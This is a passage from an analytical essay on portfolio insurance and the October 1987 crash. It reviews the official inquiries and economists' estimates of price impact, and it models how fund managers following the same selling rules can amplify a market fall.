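Traders could sell ahead of portfolio insurers without inside information. Carlson notes that a trader who read the newspapers, or knew how the models worked, could have guessed that the insurers would sell.

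Grossman proposed displaying large orders in advance so that buyers could prepare. In October some traders saw the sales coming and sold, which casts some doubt on the proposal. But by Friday afternoon buyers had only a weekend to find the money, and they didn't know how large the backlog was, which the displays would have shown.

Still, a trader who sells ahead profits only by buying back. The Task Force's tables include these traders in a wider group of "trading-oriented investors", which bought about $15.9 billion of futures over the five days and sold $12.8 billion. From Thursday to Tuesday the group sold about $1.2 billion more stock than it bought, but it was still a net buyer across the two markets. Selling ahead may have made the fall faster and steeper, but over the week the group took on some of what the insurers were selling.

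### Monday 19 October

London's market had fallen 10 percent by midday London time, before New York opened. By 9:30 in New York, almost $500 million of sell orders had piled up in the SuperDot order system. Half came from index arbitrageurs, and the rest included orders from a few portfolio insurers whose clients allowed them to sell stocks as well as futures. One mutual fund group sold about $500 million of stock in the first half hour.

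Many specialists did not open trading in their stocks during the first hour. At 10:00, according to Carlson, 95 of the stocks in the S&P 500, representing 30 percent of its value, had not traded. The index uses each stock's latest price, which for these stocks was Friday's, so the index was too high. Futures had opened on time at much lower prices. Index arbitrageurs saw what looked like a record gap and sold stocks, but many put off buying futures because they expected futures prices to fall further. When the stocks opened, the sales went through at far lower prices than the arbitrageurs had expected, and the gap almost disappeared. Just before 11:00 the arbitrageurs rushed to buy futures, and the market rose for most of an hour.

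At about 10:30 one insured investor that had been selling futures began to sell stocks too, because futures had become so cheap by comparison. It sold 13 baskets of stock, each worth almost $100 million, and by 2:00 had raised just under $1.1 billion. A specialist on the exchange floor described the experience to a regulator as "boom, another sell order, then boom, another sell order". The Task Force did not name the investor, but the magazine Financial History (2018) identifies it as the General Motors pension fund, whose orders came from Wells Fargo Investment Advisors.

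The late-morning rally ended at about 11:40. Between then and 2:00, the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950, and insurers sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of stock. At 1:09, a news report quoted the chairman of the SEC as saying that he might at some point discuss a "very temporary" trading halt with the exchange. Traders worried that they would be unable to sell if the exchange closed, and some sold at once. The chairman later testified that the report had combined two separate remarks.

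At about 2:00 New York lost two large sources of selling. The General Motors fund stopped selling, and many index arbitrageurs withdrew because SuperDot was running too late for them to rely on it for their sales. The Dow climbed back to 2,000 by 2:45.

But the arbitrageurs had also been important buyers of futures. Without them, the futures price dropped to 20 points below the S&P 500 index. Insurers with no authority to sell stocks still sold another $660 million of futures in the last hour and a half. Many large investors in New York had no authority to buy futures, so they could not take advantage of the low price. But they could see the price, and it suggested that stocks were overpriced and about to fall further. The Dow fell from 2,000 to 1,738 in the last 75 minutes. Futures ended the day down 29 percent.

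Insurers sold $4 billion of futures that day, and three of them accounted for $2.8 billion. The Task Force still concluded that they had sold only "a small fraction" of what their models required.

### Tuesday and the Federal Reserve

Vendors that worked with a one-day lag had sold only enough on Monday to respond to Friday's fall. If they followed their models, they would have to sell again on Tuesday in response to Monday's fall.

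Prices opened sharply higher on Tuesday, and the Dow gained almost 200 points in the first hour, while portfolio insurers sold nearly $900 million of futures. From 10:00 the futures price fell 27 percent in a little over two hours, to a level that implied a Dow of about 1,400 when the actual Dow was still above 1,700. The New York exchange had barred its members from using SuperDot for index arbitrage for their own accounts, so the traders who would normally have bought the cheap futures were largely absent.

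At 12:15 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in futures. Most insurers now had nowhere to sell, and the Dow rose about 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1:00, insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The timing suggests that the insurers' selling was pushing prices down, but the suspension also removed an alarming price from traders' screens, and a single episode cannot separate the two effects. The market turned for good at about 2:00, as a series of large companies announced plans to buy back their own shares. The Dow closed up 102 points, and by the evening companies had promised more than $6 billion in buybacks.

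The Task Force thought that the financial system had come closer to breaking down at midday on Tuesday than during Monday's much larger fall. The danger came from delayed payments. A futures exchange's clearinghouse collects money each day from traders who lost and pays it to those who gained. On Monday the Chicago clearinghouse collected $1.6 billion in extra payments during the day, but under its rules it did not pay the winners until Tuesday. Two New York investment banks then had to wait until after 3:00 that afternoon for about $1.5 billion, although they had already credited their customers with the money. False rumors spread that the clearinghouse was failing. Some investors stayed out of futures as a result, and some banks withdrew credit from the firms that most needed it.

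Before trading began, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had affirmed in a one-sentence statement "its readiness to serve as a source of liquidity". Carlson explains that it backed this up by supplying money to the banking system earlier in the day than usual, easing the rules on lending out its Treasury securities and encouraging banks to keep lending to other financial firms. No clearinghouse defaulted. The Task Force believed that without this intervention far worse consequences had been a real possibility.

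### The illusion of liquidity

The Federal Reserve offered credit, which could help firms pay what they owed, but the insurers needed buyers. The Task Force described the apparent abundance of buyers as an "illusion of liquidity". In its view, insurers understood that they could not sell huge amounts of stock quickly without driving down the price, but they thought futures were different because so many contracts changed hands every day.

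Much of that volume came from the market makers on the Chicago trading floor, who buy and sell all day but usually hold little overnight. On Monday they bought about 48,500 contracts and sold almost as many, ending the day with only 1,743 more than they started with, worth $221 million. Insurers sold about 34,500 contracts that day. The specialists in New York also had limited capacity to absorb the selling. The Task Force estimated their total buying power at the start of Monday at no more than $3 billion, while insurers were at least $8 billion behind in their selling. The specialists ended up buying just under $486 million more stock than they sold.

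Trading volume was therefore a poor measure of how much stock anyone was willing to keep. The investors who could have held the stock were those who thought it cheap, and they needed time to study prices before committing money. A fund that tested selling futures in an ordinary week would have found plenty of buyers, at a cost close to the 0.33 percent Abken assumed. On Monday afternoon, with futures 20 points below the index, selling them brought in about 9 percent less than the quoted value of the stocks.

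### Did the strategies work as specified?

The three senses of the phrase lead to three different answers.

The formulas' calculations appear to have been correct. The Task Force reports no case of a model that returned the wrong order for the prices it received, and advisers kept producing instructions throughout the week. But on Monday morning nearly a third of the S&P 500 still stood at Friday's values, so a model that used the index at 10:00 would have calculated correctly from prices that were partly out of date.

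Portfolio insurers sold far less than their formulas called for. The Task Force estimated that the formulas required $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over the week. The constant-proportion rule gives a similar figure. With a multiple of three and continuous trading, the number of shares a fund holds varies with the square of the price. The Dow fell 31 percent between Tuesday 13 October and the following Monday, which would leave a fund with 0.69², or 48 percent, of its shares. For $60 billion of insured stock, that means sales of about $27 billion, with each sale valued at the price when it was made.

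The Task Force's tables show that insurers sold about $13.7 billion of futures and stock from Wednesday to Tuesday and bought back about $2.6 billion. Their net sales of roughly $11 billion were between 37 and 55 percent of what the formulas required. The true share may be somewhat higher because the records are incomplete.

Some insurers fell behind by design, and others because they hoped for a recovery. Of the 80 pension funds that answered one of the Task Force's surveys, 11 had insurance programs in place on 19 October. Most of these did not fully follow their programs' instructions, and some had abandoned the programs altogether. The General Motors fund sold about 26 million shares in its 13 baskets and, according to one account in *Financial History*, had another 27 million to sell before the close. The fund's manager, Gordon Binns, never discussed the decisions he made that afternoon.

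It is harder to judge whether the strategies delivered what their sellers had promised. Jacobs quotes an LOR advertisement saying that the strategy "assures a minimum required portfolio return". Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, found that most programs met that standard but that many did worse than expected. As a co-founder of LOR he had an interest in the answer, though he conceded that the crash had undermined the assumptions that trading would be cheap and that prices would not jump.

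But a fund could pass even if its trading rule had contributed little. The earlier example fund with a multiple of three could have made no trades during the whole 31 percent fall in the Dow and still ended with 81.4, above its floor of 80, because of the cash it already held. Rubinstein similarly thought that differences between programs probably depended more on how much protection they already had in place than on how much they traded during the crash, and that conservative programs probably did better than aggressive ones.

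Insured funds had also taken on more risk before the crash. In the Task Force's survey, they held 56 percent of their assets in stocks at the end of September, against an average of 46 percent for all the pension funds that replied. Managers had reasoned that insurance would let them sell quickly if the market fell sharply. Some of these funds may have kept their promised minimum and still lost more than they would have without insurance, because without it they would have held less stock.

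The portfolio insurance models calculated their orders correctly, but many managers delayed the orders or did not carry them out, which held back the selling. The usual account, in which every fund followed its rule correctly and the combined result was a disaster, is therefore wrong about the first part. If all the managers had obeyed promptly, insurers would have tried to sell about twice as much into a market that was already short of buyers. Nobody had planned this restraint, and it was imperfect because each postponed order added to a backlog that other traders could see and sell ahead of.

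That makes 1987 a less clear example of individually correct behavior causing collective harm. How much of the fall the insurers caused is also disputed. The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), doubted that the insurers' sales, together with index arbitrage, had set off a cascade. The week does support a narrower conclusion about testing. With tens of billions of dollars following similar formulas that October, the funds could not have made all the required trades at anything near the prices that simulations on past data had assumed.

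## Did portfolio insurance cause the crash? The dispute from 1988 to 2023

Portfolio insurers sold about $13.7 billion of futures and stock in a week when the Dow fell by almost a third. Investigators largely studied the same trades but disagreed about how much of the fall those sales had caused. The Task Force reported in January 1988, and the two regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for stocks, followed at the start of February. Economists then argued for decades over whether sales of that size could move the whole market so far.

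### Three official accounts

The Task Force blamed portfolio insurers most. In the summary that Shiller quotes, it said the trade deficit and the tax bill triggered the first decline, which then "ignited mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by the insurers and a few mutual funds. It thought traders who sold ahead of the insurers pushed prices down further, and the insurers' formulas then required more sales.

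The CFTC, the futures regulator, rejected this explanation in its *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988). It tested what it called the cascade theory, in which bad news lowers stock prices, insurers respond by selling futures, and futures become cheap compared with stocks. Index arbitrageurs then buy the futures and sell stocks, so stocks fall again and insurers have to sell more futures. CFTC staff divided the records of sixteen large firms into half-hour intervals and looked for this sequence.

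Portfolio insurers sold futures all day on Monday 19 October 1987, but their heaviest selling did not coincide with the market's steepest falls. Arbitrageurs' stock sales made up about 6 percent of the New York Stock Exchange's volume. Index-related trades had made up about 17 percent on two days in September 1986, when the market fell much less. Arbitrage also dropped off after 2:00 p.m. on Monday, before the worst part of the afternoon.

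CFTC staff also doubted that futures had been as cheap that morning as they looked. Because the S&P 500 index included out-of-date prices, they built a substitute index from stocks that were trading almost continuously. At 10:00 futures appeared to be 10 to 12 points below the S&P 500, but they were almost level with the substitute. The staff thought professional arbitrageurs were unlikely to have sold huge amounts of stock because of a gap that was not real.

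Finally, the CFTC argued that if trading mechanics alone had caused the fall, prices should have recovered when the selling stopped, but they stayed low. On 26 October, a day with no reported index arbitrage, the Dow fell 157 points and closed only 55 points above its close on the 19th. It ended the year about where it had started. The CFTC concluded that "a massive change in investors' perceptions" had brought on the selling.

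These findings count against the theory of a loop between futures and stocks, but they don't rule out portfolio insurance as a cause. A fund that sells its stocks directly puts pressure on their prices without any arbitrageur. The CFTC contrasted arbitrage with other sales of whole baskets of stock, which were larger in every half hour after 10:00. By its own count, portfolio insurers sold 39.9 million of the roughly 52 million shares in those other sales that day.

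The argument about the false gap is also weaker than it looks. In Carlson's account, arbitrageurs sold stocks that morning because they believed the gap was real, and a sale lowers prices just as much when the seller is mistaken. The insurers' heaviest selling also did not have to coincide with the steepest falls, since other traders could anticipate it and sell first.

The failure to recover is the CFTC's strongest point. It suggests that many investors had come to think stocks were worth less, although the crash itself may have helped change their minds by showing them how risky stocks could be.

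The SEC took a position between the other two. Its staff wrote a 900-page report but could not say precisely what had caused the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Study Says Market Has Become Even More Volatile*. In *Testimony of David S. Ruder* (1988), the SEC's chairman told a House subcommittee that investors' changed view of the economy had set off the decline. He said that large institutional sales of stock and futures had been "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating the declines", but not the sole cause.

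Ruder's figures depend heavily on the interval chosen. Over the whole of Monday, arbitrage, insurance and other basket selling came to 21 percent of the volume in S&P 500 stocks. Between 1:00 and 2:00, insurance and arbitrage alone made up more than 40 percent, and in three ten-minute periods they exceeded 60 percent. For the last hour, however, he mainly blamed panic selling by many kinds of investor and a lack of buyers. He added that the low futures price had discouraged people from buying stocks.

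Both regulators had a stake in whether portfolio insurance was blamed for the crash. The CFTC, not the SEC, oversaw the futures market, where portfolio insurers did most of their selling. Ruder, the SEC's chairman, used his testimony to call for larger deposits from futures traders and for coordinated supervision of the stock and futures markets, possibly under one agency.

### How the same sales became 12 percent and 40 percent

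These investigations gave very different figures for the insurers' share of futures trading on 19 October. An early estimate from CFTC data was 12 to 24 percent of the S&P 500 futures sold, whereas the Task Force's figure was over 40 percent.

They disagreed little about how much the insurers had sold. The Task Force counted about 34,500 contracts. The CFTC's final report has 32,700, including some sales by pension funds and trusts for other kinds of hedging, and gives their share of the market as 20 percent. The gap comes mainly from what each body divided by. Traders exchanged 162,022 contracts that day, and 34,500 is 21 percent of that. But the Task Force left out the market makers on the trading floor. Outside customers' trades came to 89,550 contracts, and 34,500 is 39 percent of those. (The Task Force's exclusions were not quite the same, which would explain why its figure is slightly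 higher.)

The early range was wide, probably because nobody routinely recorded the reasons for trades. CFTC staff had to ask firms which of their customers' sales were portfolio insurance, and found that the firms had reported too few.

The larger percentage better shows who was trying to get out of the market, because the market makers sold almost as much as they bought. But neither percentage shows how far the sales lowered prices. In a market with plenty of buyers, a group could make 40 percent of the sales and barely move prices.

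### The argument from size

Leland and Rubinstein, who invented portfolio insurance, replied to the Task Force in a 1988 article that *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) quotes. On 19 October insurers sold stock and futures equal to 0.2 percent of the value of the US stock market, and the market fell by about 20 percent. If the sales caused the fall, then selling 1 percent of all shares would cut prices by 100 percent. That implies a demand elasticity (the percentage of shares sold divided by the percentage fall in price) of 0.01. Leland and Rubinstein found this absurd for a market that people regarded as one of the most liquid in the world.

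They had sold the product, but economists with no stake in it agreed. Merton Miller wrote in 1991 that no study of how stock prices respond to sales supported the idea that so little selling could cause a fall of about 30 percent. Studies of individual stocks had generally found elasticities of 1 or more, meaning that selling 1 percent of a company's shares lowered the price by at most 1 percent. In a 1972 study of large share sales, Myron Scholes, whose option formula the insurers used, had found almost no effect on prices.

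Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz reached a similar answer from theory in 1989. They built a model of a competitive market and calculated how far stock prices would have to fall for other investors to buy what portfolio insurers were selling. The fall was about 100 times too small to explain the crash, which would put it at around a third of one percent.

Kyle and Obizhaeva explain the reasoning behind such results. Investors earn roughly 5 to 7 percent a year for bearing the risk of the entire stock market. Anyone who bought from the insurers took on less than 1 percent of that market, perhaps for only a few days, so they should have accepted a tiny discount.

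The argument is strong if there are enough buyers with time to act, but in October 1987 many potential buyers did not have money ready or were not allowed to buy futures. The studies of individual stocks may also be a poor guide to the market as a whole. An investor who buys shares in one carmaker because they have become slightly cheap can limit the risk by selling shares in another, but an investor who buys the entire market has no close substitute to sell.

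When the Task Force compared 1987 with 1929, it too argued from the size of the sales. In a passage that Kyle and Obizhaeva quote, it considered whether forced sales by investors who had bought with borrowed money could explain the 1929 crash. That would have required an elasticity of 0.3, which the Task Force called "beyond the bound of reasonable estimates". But if insurers' sales of about 0.6 percent of the market had directly caused the whole 32 percent fall in 1987, the elasticity would have been even lower, about 0.02. The Task Force avoided contradicting itself only because it also blamed news, mutual funds and traders who sold ahead of the insurers.

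### Countries without portfolio insurance

The economist Richard Roll argued in 1988 that portfolio insurance could not have triggered the October 1987 crash, because prices fell steeply around the world even though the insurers sold only in the United States. London's main index lost almost 22 percent on 19 and 20 October, according to Ruder, and Tokyo's lost 17 percent. The Hong Kong exchange closed for a week.

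This is good evidence that a market could crash without portfolio insurers of its own. It doesn't show that American insurers had no part in the foreign falls. London was already down 10 percent when New York opened on Monday, but by then London investors had seen the Dow fall for three days, with a record loss on Friday. The SEC's staff found that the US market mostly led the others.

Kyle and Obizhaeva answer Roll with a later case. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale sold €50 billion of European stock index futures that one of its traders had secretly bought. Markets in which the bank sold nothing fell about as much as the rest. The bank concluded, as Roll had, that something else must have caused the falls. Kyle and Obizhaeva conclude instead that selling pressure spreads between connected markets. Simultaneous falls fit either explanation, so Roll's evidence can't show how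 much of the American fall the insurers caused.

Roll and Miller preferred to explain the crash as a response to new information about the economy, but they had trouble identifying any. The trade figures and the tax bill were public by Wednesday, and nothing comparable emerged before Monday's much larger fall.

### What investors said

Right after the crash, Shiller surveyed investors by questionnaire and received answers from 605 wealthy individuals and 284 institutions. They rated the importance of ten news stories from one to seven, with space to add another, and answered open questions about why the market had fallen.

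Their answers gave little support to the Task Force's account of the trigger. Only three institutions and no individuals mentioned the takeover tax bill. The most common theme in the stories people added themselves was too much debt. But only 90 individuals and 55 institutions added one, and someone who sold because prices were falling might never have known what started the fall.

In Shiller's survey, nearly twice as many institutions had a stop-loss policy (10.2 percent) as used portfolio insurance (5.5 percent). Among individual investors, who were not using formal insurance programs, 10.1 percent had a stop-loss policy. He argued that portfolio insurance had mostly formalized an old habit of selling after losses, so the volume of portfolio insurers' sales overstates its effect.

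He even suggested that portfolio insurance might have helped in one respect, because a published formula is easier to predict than a manager's intuition. Other investors could learn to profit by buying when insurers sold, and some had begun to use such strategies.

The survey is weaker evidence on how much the insurers mattered. It counted investors, but three insurers made most of the futures sales on 19 October and one pension fund made more than two thirds of the insurers' stock sales. Two funds that answer "yes" to the same question may differ a thousandfold in how much they sell. A vague intention to cut losses is also easier to drop than a program with daily instructions, although many insured funds dropped theirs too.

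Shiller himself thought the crash happened because investors were unusually ready to believe in one. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions recalled thinking or talking about 1929 in the days before 19 October. When prices dropped that week, many wondered whether this was the crash they had been expecting, and sold. He thought the same fear might explain why portfolio insurance had become popular. But the investors answered after the crash, when it would have been natural to remember having worried.

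### Measuring a trade by the market's own clock

Albert Kyle worked on the Task Force's staff in 1987 and 1988. In 2023 he and Anna Obizhaeva published the most detailed attempt to show that the insurers' sales were large enough to matter after all.

They first define a bet as a decision to buy or sell a large amount for one reason, which a trader may carry out through many orders. Sales by different funds count as a single bet if the funds have the same motive, so all the portfolio insurance sales of that October count as one bet. An ordinary test of trading costs would have treated each fund's orders separately.

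Kyle and Obizhaeva then argue that economists have compared bets using the wrong unit of time. Selling 5 percent of a day's volume is more demanding in some markets than in others, because the number of bets that arrive in a day varies. Their example is a fairly ordinary large company whose stock costs $40 a share, trades a million shares a day, and typically moves by 2 percent a day. A new bet arrives in this stock about every four minutes, compared with about every second in the stock market as a whole, including futures.

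They derive the difference from two equations. Let γ be the number of bets per day and *a* the dollar risk of an average bet, meaning its size multiplied by the asset's daily volatility. The total risk traded per day, *W*, is then

*a* × γ = *W*

Prices move less between one bet and the next when bets arrive more often. Kyle and Obizhaeva assume that an average bet carries the same risk in every market when they measure it over this shorter interval, which gives

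*a* / √γ = *C*

where *C* is a constant. Dividing the first equation by the second shows that γ = (*W*/*C*)^(2/3). In their illustration, the whole market trades 6,750 times as many dollars a day as the single stock and is half as volatile, so *W* is 3,375 times as large. Raising 3,375 to the power of two thirds gives 225. One day in the market is therefore like 225 days in the stock, and selling 5 percent of the market's daily volume is like selling 5 percent of the stock's volume every day for 225 days.

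The effect on price grows by less than 225 times, because prices also move less in each of the shorter intervals. If the effect is proportional to the size of the bet, trading the same fraction of a day's volume moves the market 7.5 times as much as the stock. Selling a quarter of a day's volume would lower the stock by 1.25 percent and the market by about 9.4 percent.

The starting figure comes from more than 400,000 orders in US stocks between 2001 and 2005. Institutions placed these orders to move money from one fund manager to another, which usually means selling the old manager's stocks and buying the new one's. Such orders are useful because their timing does not depend on news about a particular company. On average, an order for 1 percent of a day's volume in the example stock moved its price by 0.05 percent.

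The estimate for 1987 uses the Task Force's records. Insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and stock from 15 to 20 October, or 67 percent of an average day's volume in the two markets combined. After adjustment for inflation and for the market's volume and volatility, each 1 percent of a day's volume sold should have lowered prices by about 0.27 percent, and all the sales together by 16.8 percent. The Dow actually fell 32 percent. The conventional assumption that selling 1 percent of the market lowers it by 1 percent implies a fall of only 0.6 percent.

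The 16.8 percent estimate is based on volume and volatility in the month before the crash. With longer periods of up to a year, the estimate falls as low as 11.9 percent. Subtracting insurers' purchases during the week from their sales gives a range of 9.7 to 13.8 percent. So by this method, the insurers' sales account for a third to a half of the crash.

### How far to trust the estimate

The result depends heavily on the assumption that impact is proportional to size. Many traders instead assume that impact grows with the square root of size, so an order four times as large has only twice the effect. When Kyle and Obizhaeva combined their method with this rule, the predicted fall in 1987 was 1.3 percent. They acknowledge that the square-root rule describes individual stocks somewhat better overall, while proportional impact does slightly better for the very largest orders in the most active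 stocks. That is some reason to prefer proportional impact for a crash. But the average order in their data was only 4.2 percent of a day's volume, and the 1987 sales were far larger than any of those orders when measured by the market's clock, so the calculation extends the proportional rule well beyond the evidence for it.

They applied the same formula to four other episodes, with mixed results.

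| Episode | Sales as a share of a day's volume | Actual fall | Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate | Conventional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week of October 1929 | 265% | 25% | 46.4% | 1.4% |
| Portfolio insurers, October 1987 | 67% | 32% | 16.8% | 0.6% |
| George Soros's fund, 22 October 1987 | 2.3% | 22% | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Société Générale, January 2008 | 28% | 9.4% | 10.8% | 0.4% |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

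The formula comes closer to the actual fall than the conventional estimate does in every case, though only slightly for 1929. Only its 2008 estimate is really accurate. Its 1929 estimate is nearly twice the actual fall, and its 2010 estimate is about an eighth of it.

Kyle and Obizhaeva attribute the formula's errors mainly to the speed of selling, which it leaves out. In 2010 one firm sold 75,000 futures contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas similar orders had previously taken five or six hours. In 1929 brokers and bankers spread the forced selling over five weeks, and some investors had kept money aside because they expected the selling. Kyle and Obizhaeva also suggest that the 1929 market was really many separate markets, since traders often specialized in one stock. If it had consisted of 125 equal markets, the predicted impact would have been one-fifth as large.

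These explanations are plausible, and the one about speed also fits 1987, because insurers sold in days what a careful manager would have sold over a much longer period. But Kyle and Obizhaeva offer them after seeing the results. Someone using the formula in advance would have to assume a speed of selling and decide where one market ended and another began, and either choice could change the answer severalfold.

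One of Kyle and Obizhaeva's calculations uses only figures available before the crash. On 23 July 1987 Leland told a House committee that a 100-point fall in the Dow, about 4 percent, could require portfolio insurers to sell $4 billion, probably over two or three days. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, those sales would have lowered the market by almost another 4 percent. The feedback gain, the further fall caused by each one percent fall, would thus have been just under one, close to the level at which a decline sustains itself. The SEC's staff had described such a spiral in a study published earlier that year but dismissed it as a remote possibility.

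Portfolio insurers fell behind on their selling from Wednesday to Friday, so the feedback was at first much weaker than Leland's figures implied. Even an evaluator who knew in July exactly how insured funds would respond would have faced estimates of price impact that differed by a factor of more than 20.

### Trigger, amplifier or sole cause

Portfolio insurance did not trigger the crash. Prices began to fall on Wednesday after bad news, and other investors sold before the insurers did. The Task Force, the insurers' harshest official critic, agreed.

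Portfolio insurance was not the sole cause either. Even Kyle and Obizhaeva's highest estimate leaves almost half the fall unexplained, and investors who had nothing to do with it sold heavily in New York and abroad. The market's failure to recover also suggests that many people had changed their minds about what stocks were worth.

The evidence supports calling portfolio insurance an amplifier of the crash, and probably a strong one. The best reason to think so is in the CFTC's own data. From about 1:30 on Monday, futures were well below even the substitute index that the agency's staff had built to remove out-of-date prices. Futures and stocks represent the same companies, so bad news about those companies should have lowered both by about the same amount. A large and lasting gap is a sign that sellers were pushing futures prices down faster than buyers would come in, and the insurers were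 the largest identified group of sellers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that sales of their size could hardly affect prices.

How much of that pressure reached stocks is less certain. Estimates of the direct effect range from under 1 percent to about 17 percent, mostly because economists disagree about how the impact of a very large sale grows with its size. None includes the effect of traders who sold because they expected insurers to sell, or of buyers who stayed away for the same reason. Shiller argued that some insured funds would have sold under an older stop-loss rule if nobody had offered them portfolio insurance. If so, the invention deserves less of the blame, but the sales would still have pushed prices down.

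## How safe rules become unsafe together: the models of 1989 and 1990

When a fund sells because prices have fallen, its sale lowers prices a little more, and other funds with the same rule then have to sell. These rounds of selling may shrink until they stop, or each may be larger than the last. The outcome depends on how much money follows the rule, how strongly the rule responds to a fall, and how far a given amount of selling lowers prices. A test of one small fund can measure only how strongly the rule responds.

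### The feedback formula

Suppose bad news lowers stock prices by *s* percent, and insured funds then sell until prices have fallen by *x* percent in total. Let *W* be the value of the insured funds' stock in billions of dollars, and let *g* be their response slope, the share of that stock they sell for each 1 percent fall. Their sales then come to *g* × *W* × *x*. If each billion dollars of sales lowers prices by *k* percent, the total fall is

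*x* = *s* + *kgWx*

and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *s* / (1 − *kgW*)

The product *kgW* is the feedback gain, the further percentage fall in price caused by each 1 percent fall. With a gain of 0.5, a 1 percent fall leads to sales that lower prices by another 0.5 percent, then another 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total fall of 2 percent. With a gain of one, each fall is as large as the one before, and the total has no limit.

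The constant-proportion rule with a multiple of three gives a response slope of roughly 2 percent. If we apply that slope to $60 billion of insured stock, the lower of the Task Force's estimates for 1987, each 1 percent fall in stock prices prompts $1.2 billion of sales.

The value of *k* depends on which estimate of price impact one accepts. Kyle and Obizhaeva's method implies that the insurers' $13.75 billion of sales should have lowered prices by 16.8 percent, or 1.22 percent per billion dollars, which gives a feedback gain of 1.46. The conventional assumption implies a fall of 0.63 percent, or 0.046 percent per billion, which gives a gain of about 0.055.

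The table shows what the formula predicts after bad news has lowered prices by 1 percent.

| Insured stock | Total fall with conventional impact | Total fall with Kyle and Obizhaeva's impact |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| $10 billion | 1.01% | 1.32% |
| $20 billion | 1.02% | 1.95% |
| $30 billion | 1.03% | 3.7% |
| $40 billion | 1.04% | 41% |
| $60 billion | 1.06% | no limit |

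If a single fund with $100 million of stock uses the strategy, the market still falls 1.00 percent under either estimate. Someone could test that fund for years without learning whether the strategy was harmless or dangerous in that market.

Gradual growth would also have given little warning. With the higher impact, growth in the industry from $10 billion to $20 billion would have added about 0.6 percentage points to the total fall, while growth from $30 billion to $40 billion would have added more than 37. The gain reaches one at about $41 billion of insured stock. With the conventional impact, it would reach one at about $1.1 trillion, half the value of all the stocks listed in New York at the time.

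These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates of what happened in 1987. The formula assumes that price impact is proportional to the amount sold, that funds sell instantly, and that their response slope and the value of their stock stay constant as prices fall. It also leaves out new buyers attracted by low prices. A gain above one doesn't mean that prices go to zero, because the selling ends when the funds run out of stock, managers stop following the rule, or buyers appear.

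The result is also sensitive to the inputs. Kyle and Obizhaeva's lowest estimate of the price fall from the same sales, 11.9 percent, reduces the gain to 1.04. Leland's July 1987 figure of $4 billion in sales for a 4 percent fall implies a gain between 0.86 and 1.22. Under the other models of price impact that Kyle and Obizhaeva tried, the insurers' sales account for a fall of at most 2 percent, and the gain is no more than 0.17.

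Insurers actually sold much less than their formulas required. Their sales of $13.75 billion during a 32 percent fall averaged about $0.43 billion for each 1 percent. Even with Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate of price impact, the gain was only about 0.52, and other causes would have had to produce roughly 15 points of the fall. This calculation restates their estimate of the insurers' contribution and is not independent evidence for it. But it shows how much could have depended on managers who delayed or ignored the formulas' instructions.

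### When selling looks like bad news

The formula treats *k* as a fixed property of the market. Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, argue that *k* depends on what investors think a falling price means. Leland, who co-invented portfolio insurance, had defended it in 1988 by arguing that the insurers' sales were too small to have caused the crash. Gennotte and Leland accept that traditional models cannot explain how so little selling lowered prices so far, but in their own model a crash can happen "even with relatively little hedging".

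In a traditional model, a lower price makes a stock a better bargain, so investors buy more of it. In Gennotte and Leland's model, investors also learn from prices. Suppose stocks fall 10 percent with no public news. An investor who sees only the price cannot tell whether the sellers know something bad about the economy or are following a hedging rule unrelated to what stocks are worth.

If this investor thinks that nine tenths of such a fall reflects bad news, a 10 percent fall lowers the investor's estimate of what stocks are worth by 9 percent. Stocks then look only about 1 percent underpriced, so the investor buys roughly a tenth as much as someone who knows that the sellers are hedging. Prices have to fall about ten times as far to attract the same amount of buying.

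A simplified version of this reasoning fits into the feedback formula. Let *k*₀ be the price impact of sales that everyone knows to be hedging, and let λ be the share of a fall that investors attribute to news. The impact of hidden sales is then

*k* = *k*₀ / (1 − λ)

With the conventional estimate of impact and $60 billion of insured stock, the gain is 0.055 when everyone recognizes the hedging, and a 1 percent fall becomes 1.06 percent. If investors attribute 90 percent of the fall to news, the gain is 0.55 and the 1 percent fall becomes 2.2 percent. If they attribute 95 percent to news, the gain exceeds one. The hedgers follow the same rule with the same amount of money in all three cases.

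Misreading on this scale could explain the gap between the rival estimates of price impact. Kyle and Obizhaeva's figure is about 27 times the conventional one, and this equation gives that ratio if investors attribute 96 percent of a fall to news. Kyle and Obizhaeva explain the large impact differently, deriving it from how quickly bets arrive in the market as a whole.

### How a small piece of news can cause a jump

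The selling described so far makes a fall larger but doesn't make the price jump. The price jumps only if hedgers' selling outweighs everyone else's buying over some range of prices. Krause explains how this can happen in a set of lecture slides, *Hedging and market crashes*. Investors who take out protection at about the same time may choose similar floors, which concentrates their selling in a narrow range. As the price falls through that range, people want to hold fewer shares in total, so a graph of demand against price, which normally slopes one way, bends backward.

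In an example with invented numbers, a market has 1,000 shares, and insured funds hold 40 of them. Other investors want to hold more as the price falls, but only slightly more if they mistake the insured funds' selling for a sign of bad news.

| Price | Insured funds hold | Others want to hold, if hedging is hidden | Total, if hedging is hidden | Total, if hedging is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
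| 100 | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 95 | 39 | 962 | 1,001 | 1,049 |
| 90 | 35 | 964 | 999 | 1,095 |
| 85 | 30 | 966 | 996 | 1,140 |
| 80 | 28 | 968 | 996 | 1,188 |
| 70 | 26 | 972 | 998 | 1,286 |
| 65 | 26 | 974 | 1,000 | 1,336 |
| 60 | 26 | 976 | 1,002 | 1,386 |

The market settles at a price where people want to hold exactly 1,000 shares in total, and the price starts at 100. Mildly bad news then makes the other investors want one share fewer at every price. If the hedging is hidden, the price falls to 95, where total demand is again 1,000.

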